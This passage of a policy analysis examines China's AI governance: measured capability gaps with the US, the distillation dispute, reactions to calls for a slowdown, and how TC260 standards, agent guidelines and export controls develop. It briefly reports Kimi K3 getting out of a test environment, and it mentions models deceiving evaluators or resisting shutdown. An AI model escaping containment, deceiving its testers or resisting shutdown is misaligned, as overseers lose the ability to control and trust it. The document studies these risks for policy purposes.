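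State media also like to cite usage figures. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, a Global Times report (Chen and Li, 2026), cites data from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. In the first week of September, developers on OpenRouter used Chinese models more than American ones for the 19th week in a row. Four of the five most popular models were Chinese. Tencent's new model came first with 14.7 trillion tokens, up 379% from the week before.

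These numbers show that Chinese models sell well, but an almost fivefold rise in a week doesn't mean the models became five times better. Price explains part of the demand. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, cost 40% less than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). OpenRouter's figures also exclude people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly.

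The parity message probably has several audiences. Foreign developers and governments are more likely to adopt a Chinese model if they think they are giving up little quality. Investors want to hear that Chinese companies can win. American officials are supposed to conclude that export controls hurt American business without holding China back. Companies also have their own reasons to claim parity. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) calls Z.AI's GLM-5.3 the latest open-weight model whose developer makes that claim.

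Officials can use the message of dependence to justify spending. A ministry that wants a state company to buy Chinese chips, which may be slower and harder to program, can cite Xi's list of weaknesses. Similarly, a security ministry asking for a new monitoring platform can cite fear of closed American models. None of this makes either message false. Both are also public, since Xinhua published Xi's remarks, so they differ mainly in emphasis.

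The two messages fit together fairly well. A Chinese official could believe benchmarks showing that China's models are close to the best and still worry about depending on foreign chips to make the next ones. In *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society says each country wants to make sure the other can't establish a technological chokepoint over it.

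### What outside measures show

Outsiders besides Stanford and Epoch AI have also measured the gap. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the estimates of Britain's AI Security Institute. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, ranks models on its own index, and *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) gives Kimi K3's place on it.

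| Measured by | Period | Result | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023–2025 | China 7 months behind on average (range 4 to 14) | Best Chinese and American models |
| Epoch AI | January–May 2026 | 4 months behind on average | Best open-weight and closed models |
| Stanford AI Index | Spring 2026 | 2.7% behind | Top Chinese and American models |
| CAISI | April 2026 | About 8 months behind | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier |
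| Britain's AI Security Institute | Start of 2025 | 6 to 10 months behind | Open models and the frontier |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Later estimate | 4 to 7 months behind | Open models and the frontier |
| Artificial Analysis | July 2026 | Third place | Kimi K3 and other companies' models |

None of these measures puts a Chinese model first overall, but they disagree about how far behind China is. Part of the disagreement comes from the units. CAISI's eight months means that V4 Pro, released in April 2026, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025, as Digital Today explains. Stanford's 2.7% is a difference between two scores, and what it means depends on the scale. Suppose that the scores are ratings of around 1,500, like those that the website Arena calculates from users' votes on pairs of answers. A 2.7% lead would then be about 40 points, and users would prefer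 the better model

1 / (1 + 10^(−40/400)) ≈ 0.56

or 56% of the time. Most people wouldn't notice such a difference in conversation, but the same two models could be much further apart on a hard task such as breaking into a server.

The two Stanford percentages probably come from different tests, so comparing them can also mislead. Bank of China's researchers cited a gap of 0.3% for 2024, and the later figure is nine times as large, but the British estimates suggest that the gap shrank over roughly the same period.

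Months have a problem of their own, because a lag depends on how fast the leader is moving. Epoch AI's lag of four months for open-weight models in 2026 corresponds to 8 points on its index. The frontier had been advancing by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, and at that speed 8 points would take

8 / 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months

so the leading companies had probably sped up. A follower can therefore be fewer months behind without having come any closer in ability. An official who saw only that the lag had fallen from seven months to four might be too pleased. (The two figures also compare slightly different groups, since not every open-weight model is Chinese.)

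The estimated gap also depends on the choice of model and test. CAISI scores models on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored about 200 points more than Kimi K2.5, another recent Chinese model, so if Kimi K2.5 solved half of some set of tasks, V4 Pro would solve about 76%. Anyone who tested Kimi K2.5 instead of V4 Pro would have greatly overestimated the gap.

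Moonshot's Kimi K3 narrowed the gap again in July. On Arena it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, which is building the parts of a website that users see. On Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but Fable 5 on only 12. K3 was much further behind at exploiting software flaws, though CAISI had to rely on a single benchmark with 41 tasks for this and warned that its estimate was less certain than those for other models.

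CAISI has an interest in finding that China is behind, because it belongs to the U.S. Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls, and such a finding makes the controls look effective. In September 2025 it wrote that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones even in cost, although most customers praise their low prices. But CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap doesn't look like an outlier. Epoch AI's average is seven months, and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave a range of six to nine months in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* in June.

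All these measures date a model from its release, so they miss models that companies use only in private. American companies certainly have some, and Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios it was quite possible that the Chinese had very good models they hadn't shown anyone.

A fair summary for mid-2026 is that China was four to eight months behind in general ability, very close in ordinary conversation and some kinds of coding, and further behind in advanced hacking. "Near parity" is therefore generous, though it would have been a much greater exaggeration in 2023. Xi's remark about disparities has proved more accurate, partly because it was vague.

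### The dispute over distillation

There is a separate argument about how much of the progress is China's own and how much comes from distillation (training on a better model's answers). In February 2026, according to Just Security, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of sending Claude more than 16 million requests through over 24,000 fake accounts. OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek's staff had found ways around its access restrictions. In April the White House made a similar accusation against Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

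The most detailed accusation came on 8 September, in a joint advisory by the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The agencies named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies that Anthropic had accused. They alleged that distillation was the core of these companies' strategy, and that the companies hid it by spreading their requests across accounts, cloud providers and proxies. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* says that, in the agencies' account, Beijing tacitly encouraged the companies but did not direct them. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) makes the weaker claim that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness".

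The next day, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and said distillation is a normal practice that American companies also use, including on Chinese models (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The spokesperson also threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies. The foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and described them as smears (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026). Global Times said the agencies had provided no evidence.

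The commerce ministry's denial is odd because the ministry spends more effort defending distillation than denying that the six companies did it. It has a point about double standards, since American AI companies face lawsuits from authors and artists for training on their work without permission. But an American start-up that distils an open Chinese model is using something the model's developer chose to give away. The ministry doesn't address how this differs from opening thousands of false accounts to get around a ban.

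The American case has weak points too. The agencies say DeepSeek used Grok 4, among other models, to produce training data for R1 and another model. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, nearly six months after R1, so it can't have contributed to the original version. They also allege that Moonshot distilled Fable 5 for its Kimi models. Fable 5 had been out for barely five weeks when Moonshot announced K3, and Anthropic had switched it off for part of that time. Moonshot might have used it to refine K3, but most of K3's abilities must have come from somewhere else.

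The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why K3 was so much weaker at exploiting software than at other tasks. This is plausible, since American developers block many questions about hacking, which leaves fewer answers to train on. But Z.AI greatly improved the same skill in about two months by training GLM-5.2 further, so Chinese companies evidently have other ways to build it.

If much of China's progress comes from distillation, its developers can follow American companies closely but will find it hard to overtake them by copying. Better American defences against distillation would also widen the gap again. Chinese officials therefore have a reason to find out how much their developers depend on distillation, and the CAC can ask about training data during an inspection. There is no public sign that it has asked any of the six companies about Claude.

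### The American calls for a slowdown

On 12 September, four days after the distillation dispute began, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published a long essay calling for slower AI development around the world. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed it, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Amodei warned that swarms of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months, and wrote that slowing development would need China's cooperation. He also called for continued restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, which he expected to widen America's lead significantly over the next three to five years.

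Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, replied on the 14th that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. A Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook". In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), reporters counted 12 mentions of China, and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argued that Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper open-source competitors.

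State media had been preparing this argument for months. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (June 2026) had already dismissed an Anthropic paper on competition with China as lobbying, and cited the company's advertisements for "geopolitical analysts" at up to $295,000 a year. Outside China, Jeffrey Ding's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI, compared the company's May paper on the subject to religious dogma.

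The critics are right that the essay asks China to cooperate with a plan partly meant to hold it back. Lee asked what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington also restricted China's access to computing power. An equal slowdown would leave China roughly where it was, several months behind, and chip controls would widen the gap. No Chinese government was likely to accept that after spending years catching up.

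The replies from Guo and Global Times are about Amodei's intentions and hardly address the technical claims, which could be right even if the company has a commercial motive. One of the newspaper's own experts was more careful. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics specialist in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said that AI companies gain influence and higher valuations by making their technology sound dangerous, but that people should still take the long-term risks seriously. Analysts at Fudan University had examined an earlier Anthropic proposal for a pause with similar care. They suspected the company of positioning itself, but explained accurately that the pause depended on laboratories in several countries stopping together, with verification.

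The official dismissal looks less complete given that, on the day Guo spoke, TC260 released version 3.0 of the Framework, which includes a warning that AI is speeding up its own progress and might exceed human control. In The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Wagner said that Amodei and the Chinese government had more in common than people assumed. Donald Trump was more dismissive than Beijing, calling fears of extinction from AI a "hoax" and saying that "whoever wins AI, wins".

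The reaction to Amodei suggests that officials won't discuss a slowdown on terms that assume a permanent American lead, but it is poor evidence of how seriously they take frontier risk.

### How the gap affects the reading of risk

Some people in Chinese industry think the country is too far behind to have frontier risks yet. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk that American companies were debating. Thorbecke reports that Xu said developers might have to speed up before they could "also feel the risks". Xu acknowledged the need for balance, but this is still a strange argument for going faster, and going faster would also benefit Huawei, which sells AI chips.

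Anthropic's and OpenAI's models showed alarming hacking abilities first, so American testers had more to worry about. An official who thinks China is a year behind can reasonably treat American accidents as an early warning and spend this year's budget on data leaks. That may be partly why CAICT ranked loss of control so low in 2025.

The view has become harder to defend since then. Kimi K3 got out of a test environment in the summer of 2026. A recent DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warns that the behaviour of agents can be "untrustworthy". Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argues that Chinese companies are further along with AI that improves itself than many Westerners realise, partly because Chinese researchers use different words for it. If so, outsiders who search their papers for "recursive self-improvement" would miss much of the work, and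 Chinese officials who search only for that phrase might too.

Officials can't easily take credit for China's parity in AI and also treat the danger as foreign.

*Red Lines* argues that governments should ask what Chinese systems can do instead of how far behind they are. The paper focuses on threats to the United States, but its advice applies at least as well to Beijing, because a model that can hack a hospital in Wuhan is no less dangerous when a better one exists in San Francisco.

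The gap is still useful for estimating how long officials have to prepare. Mythos Preview was announced in April 2026, so a lag of four to eight months would put a Chinese model with similar abilities between August and December. GLM-5.3, which matched Mythos 5 at finding software flaws but not at exploiting them, arrived in August. Chinese officials who read about Mythos in April therefore had about four months before a Chinese company had a model with a similar ability to find flaws, and Z.AI gave them another two weeks by holding back the weights.

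## How monitoring feeds into rules and standards

About four months after Anthropic announced Mythos, a Chinese model could find software flaws about as well as Mythos could. Chinese officials can publish guidance in that time, but they have taken much longer to produce a rule with an accompanying test. The Interim Measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023. The national standard that companies now use for their security assessments followed in November 2025, although a less formal TC260 document filled part of the gap.

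In outline, addressing a risk becomes an obligation in four steps. First, experts describe the risk in a report or an alert. Second, TC260 adds it to the Framework. Third, TC260 writes a technical standard with tests for it. Fourth, the CAC applies the standard when it reviews filings, or issues a regulation with other ministries. A company can ignore the risk during the first two steps with little consequence, but by the fourth, ignoring it may prevent the company from launching its product.

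The CAC has relied heavily on standards. Geopolitechs observes that the regulator did not rush to issue more binding rules after those on generative AI, and instead kept its influence through the standards committee TC260. Such a committee can revise a standard more easily than several ministries can agree on a regulation. But under this approach, a risk can stay in official documents for years without anyone having to test for it.

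### AI agents, from alert to guidelines

Officials moved fastest on AI agents. CAICT's industry alliance was working on agents before OpenClaw became popular, and 13 companies signed its commitments on agent safety in early February 2026. On 5 February, MIIT's vulnerability database warned of "relatively high security risks" in some versions of OpenClaw. CNCERT issued its own warning in mid-March, and a week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", apparently a joke about the agent's claws. AI Safety in China reports that the phrase received more than a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu, and that WeChat users forwarded a newspaper report on CNCERT's warning more than 100,000 times.

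TC260 began work on standards soon after the warnings. It drafted a practice guide for people who install, configure, use and remove OpenClaw, and on 4 April it made agent safety one of its six priorities for the year. It later proposed eight agent standards, and AI Safety in China expects the first to be a basic security framework. The CAC and two other agencies issued their joint guidelines on 8 May, about three months after the first alert. The Framework did not have a separate heading for agents until September.

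The Framework therefore came near the end of the process. That was probably the right order, since people were already giving OpenClaw access to their email and files. Officials could move quickly because the failures were easy to see and resembled the data leaks and malicious software that CNCERT and MIIT had dealt with for years.

Even for agents, monitoring has not fully fed into rules and standards. The May guidelines tell developers to get better at detecting and stopping improper behaviour, but inspectors would find that improvement hard to measure. The filing standard predates the OpenClaw episode and tests a model's answers rather than an agent's actions, such as what it does with a user's bank account. Until TC260 finishes its agent standards and the CAC applies them to filings, a developer whose agent behaves improperly mostly risks bad publicity and having the agent excluded from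 government offices.

### Where the path stops for loss of control and biology

TC260 had included loss of control two years earlier, in the first Framework in September 2024. In January 2025 it published the AI Safety Standards System, which listed the standards it planned to write to carry out that Framework. AI Safety in China (2025) reported early that year that frontier risks had entered technical standards plans. But the final versions of the first national standards on AI security still dealt with current harms, according to AI Safety in China.

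The path has been stuck around there since. TC260 needed only four months to follow version 1.0 of the Framework with a blueprint. More than six months after version 2.0, which made preventing loss of control a governing principle, it had not published a new one. Its six priorities for 2026 are the grading of AI applications, security capability maturity, human-like services, agents, guardrails and data protection. Work on agents and guardrails could help to keep an AI system under control, but none of the six is about a model that deceives its testers or resists shutdown. ("Capability maturity" sounds promising, but it probably refers to how well a company manages security, not to how capable its model is.)

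Experts have also warned about biological misuse. According to AI Safety in China, the World Internet Conference, a forum organised by the CAC, published a report in late 2025 by about 40 Chinese and foreign specialists that covered both dangers. Zhang Yaqin, a professor at Tsinghua University, said in a lecture that December that the threat of AI misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had risen from "low" to "medium". TC260's Framework has covered such weapons from the start, but there is little further evidence connecting these warnings to rules or standards.

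| Step | AI agents | Loss of control | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert warnings | Alerts from February 2026 | World Internet Conference report, late 2025 | Same report |
| Framework | Own heading, September 2026 | Since 2024, with stronger wording later | Since 2024, but absent from the 2026 preface |
| TC260 priorities for 2026 | Yes | Only indirectly, through agents and guardrails | No |
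| Joint guidelines of May 2026 | Main subject | "Operational" loss of control only | Not among the reported risks |
| Test in the filing standard | No | No | No |

CAICT could supply some of the missing tests. Version 2.0 of its benchmark, released in February 2026, has a frontier section on self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. However, the test categories CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the benchmark, and according to AI Safety in China, it was unclear when CAICT would test the rest.

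Biology is also an awkward subject for TC260 because it is a cybersecurity committee. To write a useful test, it would need people who know which steps in making a pathogen are difficult. It could not publish the questions, but it could publish the procedure and pass mark and let an approved laboratory keep the questions secret. Regulators could require developers to have such a test done without first solving the whole problem.

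The CAC can move faster when it wants to. It published a draft regulation on AI companions in December 2025 and issued the final version with four other agencies on 10 April 2026, and the regulation took effect on 15 July. Among other things, it bans virtual partners for minors. The agencies dropped or narrowed several requirements that companies would have found hard to meet, which probably made agreement easier. A rule on dangerous capabilities would affect far fewer companies, so the slow progress there seems to be due mostly to priorities and expertise.

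### The working group that writes the standards

TC260 announced its AI safety working group, WG9, on 20 March 2026. Before then, a special group on emerging technologies had handled most of the committee's AI safety work along with subjects such as quantum computing. The new group's leaders are:

- **Chair:** Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory
- **Vice-chairs:** Zhang Zhen of CNCERT, Wei Kai of CAICT, Sheng Xiaobao of the Ministry of Public Security's Third Research Institute, and Hou Yuanwei of the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center

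At the first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". Zhou also suggested that countries might recognise each other's test results. This would save developers from repeating tests in every market, but each government would have to rely on foreign testers' results for a model that might be dangerous.

It makes sense for testers to help write the standards. The Framework warns that models may deceive their evaluators, but that warning gives inspectors little to act on. The Shanghai laboratory has tests for deception and knows how often they give unclear results. If Zhou's colleagues turned one of these tests into a standard, TC260 could ask every developer to run it.

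The arrangement also creates conflicts of interest. The Shanghai laboratory builds models, and its director leads the group that writes standards that apply to the laboratory's own products. On 2 April MIIT and nine other institutions issued measures requiring companies, universities and research institutes to have an ethics committee review AI projects before they go ahead. CAICT plans to develop supporting standards for these reviews and has said it will explore setting up a centre to carry them out. It could then help write the rules for reviewers while competing for the review work itself.

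The government seems aware of the problem. Some high-risk projects need a further round of expert review, and the measures forbid a service centre to carry out both rounds for the same project. But a centre can still apply standards that its own staff wrote. A simple improvement would be for TC260 to have one institute design a test and another run it, and then publish any large disagreement between them.

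The ethics measures apply before a project starts, so unlike filing, they might cover a powerful model that a company never offers to the public. However, the committee usually belongs to the company, and the state learns what is reported to it only if somebody passes the report on.

A less obvious danger is that the testers' blind spots will become the state's. All five leaders of WG9 come from bodies that specialise in AI, telecommunications, policing or information security. None comes from a public health or biosecurity institute. Concordia AI has joined the group as a member and has written about biosecurity, so it may raise the subject. (Its newsletter is also the main English-language source on WG9, and readers should remember that it is now reporting on a group to which it belongs.)

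### How concern reached the top

China's leaders have heard from people who worry about loss of control. Zheng Nanning, the expert who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned at a public conference three months later that AI could escape control by repeatedly improving itself, according to Concordia AI. He may have told the Politburo the same thing, but the public warning doesn't prove that he did.

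In July 2026 Xi Jinping attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time. The Straits Times reports that he said the authorities should pay close attention to AI's intrinsic and derivative risks and that AI should "always remain under human control". TC260's Framework uses similar terms, "inherent" and "derivative", for two of its three classes. Xi's speechwriters may not have taken the terms directly from the Framework, but it and the speech clearly share an official vocabulary. Xi's speeches also influence such documents, because a committee has good reason to repeat his phrases in its next one.

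The CAC then issued its own warning on 1 September, naming five kinds of AI security risk, as reported in 中新网's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). Nine days later, AI Safety in China reported in a headline that the CAC had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI and biology, probably in the same statement. This is stronger evidence than a professor's lecture, because the CAC decides which models can launch. But the preface to version 3.0 of the Framework, which TC260 released under CAC guidance on 14 September, did not list biology among the year's new dangers. The drafters may have finished the text before the CAC's statement.

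Chen Yixin, the state security minister, asked for faster progress on laws covering AI research, development, use and oversight, China Daily reports. Sun Xiaobo, who handles AI at the foreign ministry, said at the UN in August that Chinese research on a wider AI law was speeding up, according to The Straits Times.

Several groups of legal scholars have drafts or proposals ready. One from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would require developers to monitor and assess the risks of foundation models and take technical measures against catastrophes caused by loss of control. It would extend these duties to cover agents. A law like this could bypass the slow standards process, but accelerating research into legislation is still far from passing a law. State media articles in April opposed a comprehensive law as premature or too rigid for such a fast-moving technology.

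### The export controls of October 2026

China's newest reporting duty, a requirement to register certain transfers of technology abroad, comes from trade policy. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. The registration duty applied at once, but most of the restrictions were still proposals, although the headline of *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) suggests they were already in force. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that public consultation was due to close on 15 November.

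The draft covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not foreigners' use of a Chinese model through a website, app or API. A bank in Jakarta could therefore keep sending questions to a model in Hangzhou, but the developer might need a licence to install the same model on the bank's servers. The proposed controls also exclude technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers.

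The strictest proposals would ban some exports entirely. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the ban would cover core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, as well as agents that serve critical information infrastructure, national defence and core government work. These categories depend on a system's data and customers, and the ban would protect China's secrets whether or not the system was dangerous.

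The commerce ministry said the controls were also meant to prevent the misuse of AI, including systems that can write and modify malicious software by themselves. This reason matters more for frontier risk. If the final catalogue includes such a category, exporters will have to find out whether their models belong in it. The controls would then be among the first binding Chinese rules to depend on what a frontier model can do, not only on the content it produces or who uses it. But without a standard test for this ability, a company could choose a weak test and conclude that it needs no licence.

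Registration could also fill a gap in the filing system, which does not clearly cover a developer that only uploads a model's weights. On 22 October an account affiliated with state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Officials will have advance notice of each release if companies must register every model before uploading it, but will learn much less if a company registers only once.

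The timing suggests a fairly light check. The two companies finished within six days of the announcement, so unless they had started earlier, officials are unlikely to have tested the models for dangerous abilities. A commerce official may know which foreign company is getting a model without knowing that the model can hack into a power station, and it is unclear whether the CAC or the testing institutes see the registrations.

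Beijing has good reasons not to make open release much harder. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* points out that open models bring Chinese companies attention and goodwill, and challenge the American business of selling expensive closed ones. AI Safety in China said in a headline that the controls were not the end of open weights. The government may settle on a middle course, which Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* calls "tiered governance".

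Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, two legal scholars at Tongji University, have described how such tiers could work. The lowest tier would cover weak models and models that few people can get. The middle tier would cover models with both peaceful and harmful uses, if their developers could control who received them. The top tier would cover highly capable models that would pose a serious threat in malicious hands. Liao and Zhang want a permanent centre to assess open models because they found that China lacks adequate ways to judge these models' risks or track where they go. The export controls might help with tracking, but the models would still need to be tested.

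### Political content or catastrophic risk?

Foreign observers disagree about what this activity means. Some, like Alex Colville of the China Media Project, think Chinese regulators still care mainly about political content. Others think catastrophic risk is a real item on the official agenda but that Beijing has not decided how to handle it. Sheehan and Singer, for example, found growing concern in 2025 about loss of control and the abuse of open models.

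The rules that companies have to follow are the strongest evidence that the state prioritises content control. The filing standard requires hundreds of questions about socialist values but has no test for dangerous capabilities. Ministers' priorities also support this view. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) singles out the threat to China's political regime from Chen's six risks, and Chen put it first. Officials have also known about loss of control since at least 2024, so they have had time to write a test for it.

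Evidence from the past year better supports the view that the state cares about more than what chatbots say about politics. The CAC's September warning, the Framework's stronger wording and CAICT's frontier benchmark would be hard to explain otherwise, and much of the companion regulation is about children's safety. Officials can also pursue both social stability and human survival. Wang Yingchun's commentary on version 2.0 named both, along with national security, among the Framework's aims, China Daily reports.

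Each side is probably looking at a different part of the path from monitoring to rules. The obligations still focus mainly on political content, while catastrophic risk appears in speeches, research and the Framework but not in the tests that decide whether a model can launch. Some of this gap may be ordinary delay. The CAC has examined political content for years and has the staff for it, whereas the working group that might write a test for loss of control first met in March 2026.

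A compulsory capability test would be much better evidence than more speeches, because a leader can promise human control of AI without anyone having to measure anything. For example, the CAC could require the most advanced developers to test whether their models can carry out a cyberattack or help a novice make a pathogen, and to submit the results and wait for an answer before release. The standard for the test wouldn't need to be labelled compulsory, because companies already follow a recommended standard to get the filing number they need.

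Smaller signs would also help, such as a new TC260 blueprint that assigns a drafting team and a deadline to a standard on deception or shutdown, or published results from the frontier part of CAICT's benchmark. If the next filing standard covers agents but checks only whether they produce forbidden text, that would support the observers who stress content control.

The scope of a capability test would also matter. If the commerce ministry tested models for hacking ability only before export, it might just want to keep foreigners from getting a useful weapon. If the CAC required the same test before a model's release in China, that would show officials were also worried about what the model might do there.
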